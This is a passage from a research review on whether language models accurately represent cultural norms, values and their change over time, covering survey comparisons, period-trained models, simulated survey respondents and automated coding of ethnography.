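The survey also asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. The options included that it was vulgar, was inconsiderate or lacked sense. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models were at telling which societies accepted the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking.

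The link held after adjusting for how much societies differed on each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. It didn't depend on any one behaviour, and the other two complaints showed no similar link. Still, 15 behaviours is a small sample for drawing a general rule.

Reporting bias could explain the pattern, since people write about where couples may kiss but seldom about where they may talk. But a model might also do well on kissing without having learned anything specific about it. In the Global Study, societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms overall, especially for vulgar behaviour. A model could combine that tendency with a country's general reputation as religious or liberal and rank countries roughly correctly on kissing.

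Comparing societies with similar reputations would help tell these explanations apart. Algeria and Saudi Arabia come fairly close, since both are Arabic-speaking and mainly Muslim, and the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. None of the four models picked up the surveyed differences between them. On a measure where 1 means full recovery of the differences and 0 means none, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. This is only weak evidence that the models were relying on reputation, because it comes from one pair of countries and at most 30 scenarios.

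### What local languages add

For those 16 societies, the researchers also repeated the questions in the language of the local survey. Average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in the compression ratio shrank by 22% to 69%. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio improved the most, from 0.41 to 0.82, but this improvement is the least convincing because the model's correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

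Changing the language of a question can by itself raise or lower a model's ratings. If a model is asked about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German, the two countries will look more different even if the model has no more information about either. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. In two of the models, but not in the other two, the extra variation from using each country's own language matched the surveyed differences better than the English answers did. A compression ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the correlation also improves.

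### Less developed countries

The models' errors were larger for less developed countries. Across 85 societies, error had a correlation of −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of income, education and life expectancy. (This is after removing each society's overall error in level.)

Two features of the survey ratings make it unclear whether the models had learned less about poorer places. Less developed societies tended to have more unusual patterns of norms, and their average ratings for different scenarios were closer together. After the researchers adjusted for both, a small link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was detectable for the other two models. Development and the spread of the ratings have a correlation of 0.71, so the data can't clearly separate their effects.

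Adjusting for the spread may also hide a real error. If people in a poorer country truly see less difference between, say, eating on a bus and eating at a funeral, then a model that exaggerates the difference is wrong about them. But careless answers would also bring a society's averages closer together, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied greatly between societies. If carelessness explains some of the narrower spread, the mismatch is partly due to the survey.

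The models recovered somewhat more of what set Asian societies apart from the world average than of what set Western societies apart, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 recovered 38% for Asian societies and 25% for Western ones.

### The society a model assumes

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratings closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second.

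These default answers were not especially close to Americans' ratings of the scenarios. Among the 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest to the default, depending on the model. So the default resembles the model's estimate of American ratings more than the ratings Americans gave.

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, found a related default using questions adapted from *BLEnD*. Every option was normal in some culture, so there was no right answer. With no country named, six models chose the British or American option about 35% of the time, compared with 17% for an even split among the 12 cultures. Stating the user's location and asking for a locally appropriate choice moved the models towards the local culture, but it worked better for well-documented cultures than for Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and Assam, which widened the gap between them.

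### How far to trust the norms results

The main weakness of the comparison is that the survey participants were not nationally representative. In an average society, 70% were students, and the mean age was 28. Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. The students' averages had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the full sample, but this offers limited reassurance because most of the full sample were students.

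A better check compares the same survey's national averages on three sets of questions about values with those from representative surveys. The correlations were 0.73 to 0.85. Suppose that the survey's ratings of everyday norms are about as good, with a correlation of 0.75 with what the whole population would say, and that the survey's errors are unrelated to the model's. A model with a correlation of 0.30 with the survey would then have a correlation of 0.40 with the population, which is higher but still weak.

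The ratings also measure norms, not practices, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly might still wrongly estimate how many people make phone calls on buses.

The reason the models did badly is less clear. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling accept that their results can't distinguish missing knowledge from questions that failed to bring it out, or from trouble turning it into numbers. The compression ratio stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 when they reworded the question and changed the scale, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. But the models had to reply with a bare number, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so without reasoning first, which can make a large difference to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did reason, and they had the two highest correlations, but the models differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that reasoning helped. Newer models might also do better.

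*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) shows that the format of the answer scale can badly distort a model's estimates. Two small open models answered 42 questions in the role of participants in the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. For 13 questions, the numbers on the scale ran in the opposite direction to the wording, and the better model ranked the countries backwards on ten of these. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation across countries between its answers and the survey's was −0.82. When Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words, the reversals mostly disappeared. The model had apparently learned roughly which countries were more tolerant but misread the scale. The prompt in the study of everyday norms did label both ends, so this mistake probably doesn't explain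 that study's results.

### Why broad values look easier

Models have done better on broad values, though not at first. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) put ten survey questions used to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map to five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024. The map's axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival and security to self-expression. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

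Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country, rather than naming no country, reduced its average distance from that country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. Its answers moved closer for 71% of the 107 countries and territories. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

These results are now out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* that four newer models generally placed 40 countries near their latest surveyed positions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus showed clear compression. An older generation of models had compressed values as well as norms. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understated how much countries disagree on moral questions.

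Part of the contrast with everyday norms comes from the scoring. A position on the map combines the answers to ten questions, so an error on one can offset an error on another, whereas the norms study scored each scenario separately. Pooling countries and questions can inflate a model's score even more. Wang got a correlation of 0.82 by pooling all of them, but the median correlation for a single question was 0.44. The pooled figure mostly reflects that some questions get higher numbers than others in every country. To compare values with norms fairly, researchers would have to score both one question at a time.

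Broad values also correlate with one another. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the map's two axes account for about 71% of the variance between societies, and countries' positions in one round of the survey have a correlation above 0.9 with those in the next. Knowing roughly how rich and how religious a country is should therefore help a model a lot in estimating its broad values, even if that knowledge is a few years old. It won't help nearly as much in estimating how appropriate people there think it is to read a newspaper at a party.

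Predicting broad attitudes may not require a language model. Wang estimated each country's answers by averaging those of its neighbours in the same region. This method ranked the countries about as well as the model did, and its typical error was less than a third as large. Stronger models might outperform this method, but few studies include such a comparison.

Models seem to do worse on specific questions, even within one subject. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer a European survey about artificial intelligence, using the profiles of real respondents. Some reproduced differences between countries reasonably well, but all four had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work.

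Finally, the training text may already contain the survey results. The World Values Survey has published its results for decades, and other writers often quote them. The models Wang tested did best on trust in institutions, a subject with a large literature, and badly on questions such as how safe people feel. Wang suggests that models may reproduce what people say publicly about a country instead of what its residents report about themselves.

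In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate what people in 125 countries believed about their fellow citizens, specifically what share would give up some income to help limit climate change. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. To test whether the models were recalling stored figures, Powdthavee and Geiger then gave them detailed data about each country but swapped the names. The errors hardly changed, and they concluded that the models were reasoning from the data instead. That may be true of those prompts, but the data included the share of people who were themselves willing to give up income. This is the best available clue to the answer, so the models could make their estimates with little recall. The test doesn't show where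 the estimates came from when the models had only a country's name.

Memorization is less of a concern for everyday norms. The version of GPT-5 in the study dates from August 2025, two months before the Global Study's results appeared. Its training text may include findings from an older survey of 33 nations that used most of the same scenarios, but if so, they didn't help much. The three later models could in principle have trained on the new results, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher correlation than GPT-5.

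## Whether models know how cultures change

Premise 4 requires a model's answers to be true of the period the user is asking about. Someone who asks when Spaniards eat dinner usually means now, but a historian might mean 1975. A model that has learned the customs of both periods can still answer with those of the wrong period.

### Why answers come without dates

Models learn from text that people wrote over many decades, and much of it carries no date. Imagine a model that reproduced its training text perfectly. If a question names no date, the model's answer is a weighted average over the periods in which people wrote about the subject:

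$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, t),$$

where $a$ is an answer, $q$ is the question and $P(t \mid q)$ is the share of the relevant text that comes from period $t$. Suppose a town moved its dinner from ten o'clock to nine in 2015, and 60% of the text about its dinners is older than that. The model would give "ten" a probability of 60%. If it always chose the likeliest answer, it would say "ten" every time, although nobody there had dined at ten for years.

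Adding "in 2026" to a question should give recent text more weight, but only if the model can tell which text is recent. A sentence like "dinner here is at ten" gives few clues to its date. Anthropologists long wrote in the "ethnographic present," describing customs they had seen years earlier as if they were still going on. Old travel guides also use the present tense, so they too make old customs look current to a model.

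*Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a given source is often older than the developer's stated cutoff date suggests. This is because new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the filters that remove duplicates often miss outdated copies of a page. *Set the Clock* (2024) also gives the disorderly mix of dates in pretraining text as one reason for outdated answers. Its remedy is to steer a model towards what it has already learned about a chosen year, without teaching it new facts.

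No published test seems to measure how often models describe a custom as current after people have stopped following it. The closest evidence comes from surveys that have asked people the same questions about values and attitudes for decades.

### Forty countries on the map of values

In an early study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions asked in all three. Both models came closest to the latest round, which seemed reassuring. But the comparison covered only countries that a model represented about as well as a worldwide average would, and a model can match the latest survey without knowing what came before it.

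Daryani and colleagues tested whether models know how cultures have changed. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which gives each country two scores. The traditional–secular score draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, authority and the qualities children should learn. The survival–self-expression score draws on questions about happiness, trust, homosexuality, petitions and national goals. They chose 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023, including one in the latest round.

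Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate what percentage of a country's adults would choose each answer, and averaged ten replies to each question. One version of the prompt named only the country, and another also gave the year of a survey. The researchers then placed the models' estimates on the map the same way as the survey's results.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average lag in years | Countries closest to latest survey | Movement captured | Timing signal |
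|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% | 56% | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 36% | 45% | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 42% | 58% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 4.7 | 58% | 68% | 0.003 |

The distances in the table are for prompts that named only the country. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of about 0.40, and all four models did considerably better. Averaged across models, errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

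For the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, Daryani and colleagues measured the lag by finding the survey closest to each model's undated answer and counting the years between it and the country's latest survey. The average lag was 4.5 to 7 years.

The average lag makes the models look more out of date than the evidence warrants. A lag can't be negative, so errors can only raise the average, as they do when they put a country nearer to an old survey. Going by the survey dates, picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of roughly eight years. The median lag for Gemini and Qwen was zero. Some of the models' errors also point away from the past. Nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model describing an earlier period should put countries too low on both, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen put them too high on self-expression.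 The undated answers are probably an imprecise description of the recent past more than an accurate one of 2012.

The results on movement are worse. In the surveys, ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, moved clearly in one direction. When the prompts named the survey years, the models moved these countries a median of 45% to 68% of the distance in the surveys. Selecting countries with clear movement may slightly exaggerate the shortfall, because survey error will have lengthened some of the paths. Across all 36 countries that moved, Gemini and Qwen had no reliable shortfall. But the models also moved the four most stable countries too far, with a median movement of 0.11 to 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the surveys.

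Adding the year of the latest survey to a question that named no year changed the average distance between a model's answers and that survey by less than 0.01 for every model. Daryani and colleagues point out that a big improvement was unlikely, because the survey year is close to the present, which a question without a year implies. Still, the result means that adding the current year to a question won't remove the errors in a model's description of the present.

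### Whether models know when the change happened

Since most countries moved the same way, a model could do well by making every country steadily more secular and self-expressive. Daryani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling each model's steps. They first measured how well a model's step $m$ between two surveys matched the country's real step $s$:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{m \cdot s}{|m|\,|s|}.$$

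The match is 1 if the steps point the same way on the map, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The timing signal is the average match with the model's steps in the right order minus the average match after the steps are assigned to intervals at random.

Suppose a country became more secular between its first two surveys and more self-expressive between the next two. A model that predicts both steps correctly scores 1 with the steps in the right order and 0 with them swapped. Subtracting the average of those scores, 0.5, from the score for the right order gives a timing signal of 0.5. Another model predicts equal shifts toward secular and self-expressive values in both periods. Its predicted final position is correct, but it scores 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal is zero.

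The real signals were small. Gemini's was reliably above zero, Claude's was only just so, and the other two models' were not. Most countries had only three surveys, which left only two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals were stronger, and GPT-5.5's was also reliably above zero. Only Gemini's was reliably above zero in every check. Qwen captured the most movement in the ten countries with a clear direction of change, but showed no sign of capturing when any of it happened.

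Steady drift also fails to match what happens when a country reverses direction. The surveys show such reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, which gives 24 combinations of country and model. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Four of the 24 met both criteria: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan.

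Without the distance requirement, seven would have passed. Two steps in random directions would form a turn that sharp a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases, so even seven passes wouldn't be evidence of knowledge. The test is small, though, and a change in how the survey reached people could make a country seem to turn back when it hadn't.

### Ten thousand pairs of survey results

A position on the map can hide changes in the answers to individual questions that cancel out. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares questions one at a time, using 408 from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each of its 10,360 pairs consists of one country's results for one question in an earlier and a later year. The pairs cover 72 countries and the years 1985 to 2022.

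To measure how far opinion moved, they used a normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For $K$ evenly spaced answers, the distance between two sets of results $p$ and $q$ is

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|,$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$ or an earlier one. The distance is 0 if the results are identical and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other.

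One of their examples is whether people in Bangladesh thought army rule was a good way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

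The gaps add up to 75.6 points, and dividing by the scale's three steps gives 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. Saha and colleagues classify a distance of 0.20 or more as a very strong shift. But "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a quiz with one correct answer would not detect the change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted.

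Six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, predicted the survey results for each year. Saha and colleagues first asked every question without a year, to tell whether a model didn't know a country or didn't know how it had changed. For each model, they kept the 75% of question-country pairs on which its undated prediction came closest to the result of at least one survey.

Among the pairs where opinion had shifted, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same one of the two surveys in 80% to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%. These figures make the models look worse than they are, because a model can predict a change correctly and still fail this test. If support for something rose from 40% to 45% and a model predicted 55% and 60%, it would have the size and direction of the change exactly right, yet both predictions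 would be closer to the newer survey. Most of the shifts were small enough for this to matter. For very strong shifts, the share of cases where both predictions were closer to the same survey fell to between 67% and 79%.

The sizes of the predicted shifts are better evidence of whether models know how cultures change. Even for very strong shifts, the models gave identical predictions for both years in 10% to 33% of cases. When the predictions differed, the typical model captured only 26% to 40% of the shift, though it usually got the direction right. The models also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had been stable.

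Naming a year made predictions worse about as often as it made them better. The exception was the older year in pairs with a very strong shift in opinion (0.20 or more). There, naming the year brought predictions closer to the survey by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, which is small compared with the shift.

The undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, Saha and colleagues found that these present-tense answers fit the newest survey only slightly more often than chance would predict. With two surveys to choose from, the newer one was closest 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more, the newest was closest 36% of the time, against 31% by chance.

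The models predicted stable attitudes much better than changing ones. In the World Values Survey data, they predicted both years to within 0.10 for 71% of stable pairs in Western countries, 72% in the Middle East and North Africa, and 73% in sub-Saharan Africa. For strong and very strong shifts, the figures in the same regions were 35%, 16% and 19%. Changes in attitudes to democracy were particularly hard to predict, and those in attitudes to family life were easier.

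The models may know more about change than these tests show. Saha and colleagues limited replies to 120 tokens, which left little room to reason. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models recalled obscure facts much better when they reasoned before answering. None of the ten models in the two studies is among the strongest of December 2026. Daryani and colleagues also accept that a model may have stored a country's history even if adding a date to the prompt isn't enough to make the model use it.

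### From attitudes to practices

Neither study provides much direct evidence of what people do. Saha and colleagues left out questions about how often people do things. The only behaviour among the ten questions behind the map is signing a petition, and respondents say whether they have done it, might do it or never would.

The same general problem should affect what models know about practices, because text about practices also comes from many decades and is often undated. Testing a model only on current practices is also not enough, since a model that is right about weddings today may not know what has changed since 1990. Models captured 45% to 68% of the change in values in ten countries, but that is no reason to expect the same range for practices.

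Models may well do worse on everyday practices than on values. Published survey figures may help them with values, but such figures are much rarer for habits such as eating together as a family. A new phone, a rent increase or a pandemic can also change how people spend their evenings much faster than national values change. Finally, a model can predict some changes in values by assuming that countries grow more secular, but there is no similar rule for when people eat dinner.

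Some changes in practice are better recorded in text than others. If a country bans smoking in bars, thousands of news reports give the date, and complaints about smoky bars become rare. A model might therefore date the end of smoking in bars more accurately than a change in attitudes to authority. It would probably do much worse with a custom that faded without anyone announcing it, like visiting relatives on a Sunday without calling first.

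Spain's national statistics institute has repeated its time-use survey, so researchers could use the diaries to test models' knowledge of cultural change. They could ask a model what share of adults were eating at nine in the evening in each survey period, then score the size and direction of the change against the diaries. Nobody seems to have done this. Everyday norms have also changed, but the study that found that models understate differences between societies included no questions about the past.

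### Models trained on text from one period

If mixing periods is the problem, one remedy is to train a model on a single period. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for Classical Chinese.

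Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is hard. Luo and colleagues tried to remove the library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes from modern donors that appear in scanned books. An earlier model of London English from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936.

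Post-training can also introduce modern material into a model trained on old text, because developers normally use example answers from living people or modern models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from a passage in the old text, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while the probabilities from the modern Llama 3.1 8B varied little with the date of the event.

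Training only on text from the past produces a weaker model, partly because there is less of it. TypewriterLM's training text totals 54 billion tokens, and the model answered 43% of an easy multiple-choice science test correctly, against 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of that gap comes from the test's modern wording and its questions about later science. Narrower periods leave even less text. *GPT-1914*, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, reproduced period style much better than a modern model but was less coherent than GPT-4o, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025).

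A cutoff also removes only later text. TypewriterLM's training text covers more than two centuries, so its answer to a question about how people eat breakfast could mix customs from 1750 and 1910. A family of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, which *Wieszcz-XIX* lists among earlier work, has the same problem. The 2024 model was also trained on the older text, so it can still reflect an old custom.

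In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models represent their own period better than modern models do. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers and trial records. Each question specified a setting, as broad as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or as narrow as a particular author's history of education in India.

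The first test compared the probability that models assigned to authentic answers with the probability they assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930 did best. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, it preferred the authentic text 40% of the time, against 11% for the modern Qwen2.5 72B. Much of that lead comes from style, because modern models assign low probability to old-fashioned wording. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie-1930 led by only 44% to 38%.

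When the models wrote their own answers, the ranking reversed. On tasks such as writing a passage that could have appeared in a given magazine, GPT-5.6 scored 72 and GPT-6 Astra 71, while the better version of Talkie-1930 scored 33. Authentic passages averaged 90 on this scale. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of a requested year more closely than Talkie-1930 did, probably because learning from old text doesn't teach a model to distinguish the style of 1850 from that of 1910.

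GPT-5.4's score on the same tasks fell from 68 to 54 when Underwood and colleagues gave it the wrong settings, so modern models can use a stated setting. This doesn't contradict the weak effect of naming a year in the surveys, because the settings included the type of writer and publication as well as the date. The best models still exaggerated what now seems strange about the period, using "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have and making women too pious.

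These scores measure whether an answer resembles what people published, not whether it describes what they did. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. A model of 1910 might learn from conduct books how a hostess should serve dinner but very little about what her cook ate.

To study recent changes, it would be more useful to train two models on separate periods, such as 1995 to 2000 and 2020 to 2025, with the same mix of forums, newspapers and guidebooks in both. A difference between their answers could point to a custom worth checking, though it could also mean only that people had started writing about something they had always done.

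## Arguments for and against using model output as evidence about a culture

Premise 5 is that a user can tell which answers to trust. Some uses hardly depend on this premise. An interviewer who asks a model to suggest interview questions about weddings will soon learn from the people she interviews which questions were silly. Someone who cites a model's answer as evidence gets no such correction, so something about the answer has to show whether it is reliable.

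### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the best general argument for taking model output seriously in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think people should compare models with writing, print and libraries rather than with intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas and practices pass from mind to mind, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval. On this view, someone who asks a model for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

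Farrell and colleagues also compare models with prices and government statistics, which leave out most of what they summarise but are still useful. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can react without knowing anything about the harvest. A model is also an incomplete summary of text, but this is a weak objection to using it as evidence, since most evidence about large populations is an incomplete summary.

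But statistics offices publish their methods, so economists can learn that gross domestic product omits most unpaid housework. Users of a language model usually can't find out what it omits. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training text and least accurate about rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, add that a model's output may give no sign that a situation is rare. For example, a paragraph about weddings in a village in Assam can sound as confident as one about weddings in Texas.

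### A cheap source of hypotheses

A hypothesis doesn't have to be true to be worth testing, so this is the easiest use to defend. If it costs $g$ to generate a suggestion and $c$ to check it, and a share $q$ of the suggestions turn out to be right, then

$$\text{cost per confirmed custom} = \frac{g + c}{q}.$$

Researchers extracted Mango, a database of about 167,000 statements, from GPT-3.5 for $112, or less than a tenth of a cent per statement. If a local informant needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Checking ideas has always taken more work than generating them, so a model helps only if its suggestions are more often right, or more interesting, than a researcher's own.

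Even old models' suggestions are often right, as GPT-3.5's were when Ziems and colleagues tested it on Indonesia and Nigeria. It is less clear whether the suggestions are interesting, because local people there also named customs that much stronger models never produced. A team that tested only a model's suggestions would never ask about those customs. Researchers could measure the benefit of a model's list by giving two teams the same number of interview hours, giving the list to only one team, and comparing what they learned.

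### Stand-ins for survey respondents

In silicon sampling, a model answers a survey in the role of people with given backgrounds, and some of the results are impressive. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), an early study by Argyle and colleagues used the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's answers and the participants' own. Wang notes in a review of earlier work that GPT-4 has also predicted the effects of treatments in 70 survey experiments in the United States. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes a project in which further training on national results from global surveys brought models' predictions closer to the real answers, even for countries and questions left out of the training.

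Votes are easier to predict, though, because the descriptions in that kind of study usually include the person's party. Wang's own experiment shows that a model may make little use of the other details. When a small model was given only a European respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across countries between its answers and the survey's was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding more personal details didn't consistently improve it. The model's predictions for individuals were close to useless throughout. Its answers seem to have reflected associations with the country, regardless of the person described.

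Models predict people's answers much better when given transcripts of interviews with them or their own survey answers. In research that Wang reviews, models with this information matched people's answers 82% to 86% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. But someone has to interview or survey the people first.

Simulated respondents can also match every total in a survey without resembling anyone who took it. Suppose half the households in a town eat at nine and watch television, and the other half eat at seven and play cards. A model could invent equal numbers of households that eat at nine and play cards and households that eat at seven and watch television. Its totals for mealtimes and pastimes would be correct, but no household in the town would match any that it invented.

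To detect this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's complete sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person, and then to the most similar other real person. Their score is

$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{simulated})}{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{other real})},$$

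where $d_{95}$ is the distance within which 95% of people have their closest match. A score of about 1 means that the simulated people are as good a match as a second sample of real people would be.

On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer from the real totals, ignoring connections between questions, scored 1.16, and one that also took account of how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. The pattern was the same on an American election survey. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4, more reasoning, or a full record of the simulated person's earlier answers brought some scores close to or below the first program's, but never below the second's.

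The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because both programs used the answers they were scored against, so no one could build either without survey data. Wrong combinations of answers also don't matter when estimating only how many people eat at nine, but they could undermine a claim such as "families who eat late watch more television", and a good match with the totals wouldn't reveal the problem.

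### Reading ethnography

Anthropologists have written a great deal about particular cultures. To compare cultures, researchers turn these descriptions into codes, such as whether a ritual includes dancing, which is slow work for experts. A model can code a passage without relying on stored knowledge of the culture, and anyone who doubts a code can check the passage it came from.

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested seven models on 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures, typically about 650 words long. The models coded 115 features, including the purpose of the ritual, how people moved and how intense the experience was. One expert had already coded nearly all of these features. The models also coded six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing in unison, which two experts had coded independently before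 resolving their disagreements.

The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. DeepSeek V3.1 had the best average for the 115 features, 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39. (One passage of the paper gives 0.47 for the best result.) The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on actions such as dancing, which texts usually state outright. Scores were below 0.30 for features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. On the six synchronised behaviours, the best average was 0.54.

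Unlike the other six, Perplexity Sonar received only the name of the ritual, the culture and the publication, and had to find the rest on the web. It did no better than the others overall, and did better on European rituals than on those from anywhere else.

These scores may be too pessimistic, because the human coding wasn't very reliable. On the synchronised behaviours, individual coders missed an average of 51% of the features that were present and wrongly recorded 4% of those that were absent. If the single expert made errors at the same rates on the 115 features, then in 1,000 judgments the expert would record 156 features, while 258 were really present. Only 126 would be on both lists, and a perfect model would get

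$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 126}{258 + 156} \approx 0.61.$$

This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over features, but it suggests that the best models got about two thirds of the way to the highest score they could have reached.

The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts included definitions but no worked examples. Goodall and colleagues recommend automatic coding only for concrete yes-or-no features that the text describes explicitly, with people checking the results. That recommendation seems about right, and automatic coding would still save a lot of work within those limits.

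### Can a user tell good answers from bad ones?

The ethnography study also provides some of the most direct evidence on premise 5. Four of the models coded everything ten times, so Goodall and colleagues could test whether consistent answers were more accurate. The most common answer was right 81% of the time when more than 90% of a model's answers agreed, and 68% of the time when half or fewer agreed.

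That difference is useful, but about 84% of the features were absent, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right more often than the models were when their answers were most consistent. The figures pool two reasonable models with two very small ones, and the link between consistency and accuracy was much stronger for GPT-OSS 120B than for the rest. Consistency can help a user decide which answers to check first, but even the most consistent answers still need checking.

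Consistency across a model's answers is an even worse guide to everyday practices. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that answers should not vary when a question has one right answer, but should vary when they are supposed to represent different people. A question about breakfast in Andalusia is both kinds of question. If the model answered "churros" ten times, it would be consistent but wrong. If it gave a mixture of toast, biscuits and black coffee, it might be close to the truth or it might be guessing, and the user can't tell which.

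Asking a second model is a weak check because it has probably learned from much of the same text, and models often miss cultural errors when they judge answers. For now, premise 5 holds mainly where the user can compare the answer with another source.

### Invented customs and errors with no source

A model learns to produce likely text, so when asked what a custom means, it is likely to give an explanation even if it hasn't learned one. Uzor and colleagues measured this problem for Igbo culture and found that models invented most of their explanations, although the result depends on one strict linguist's judgments and the models are now old.

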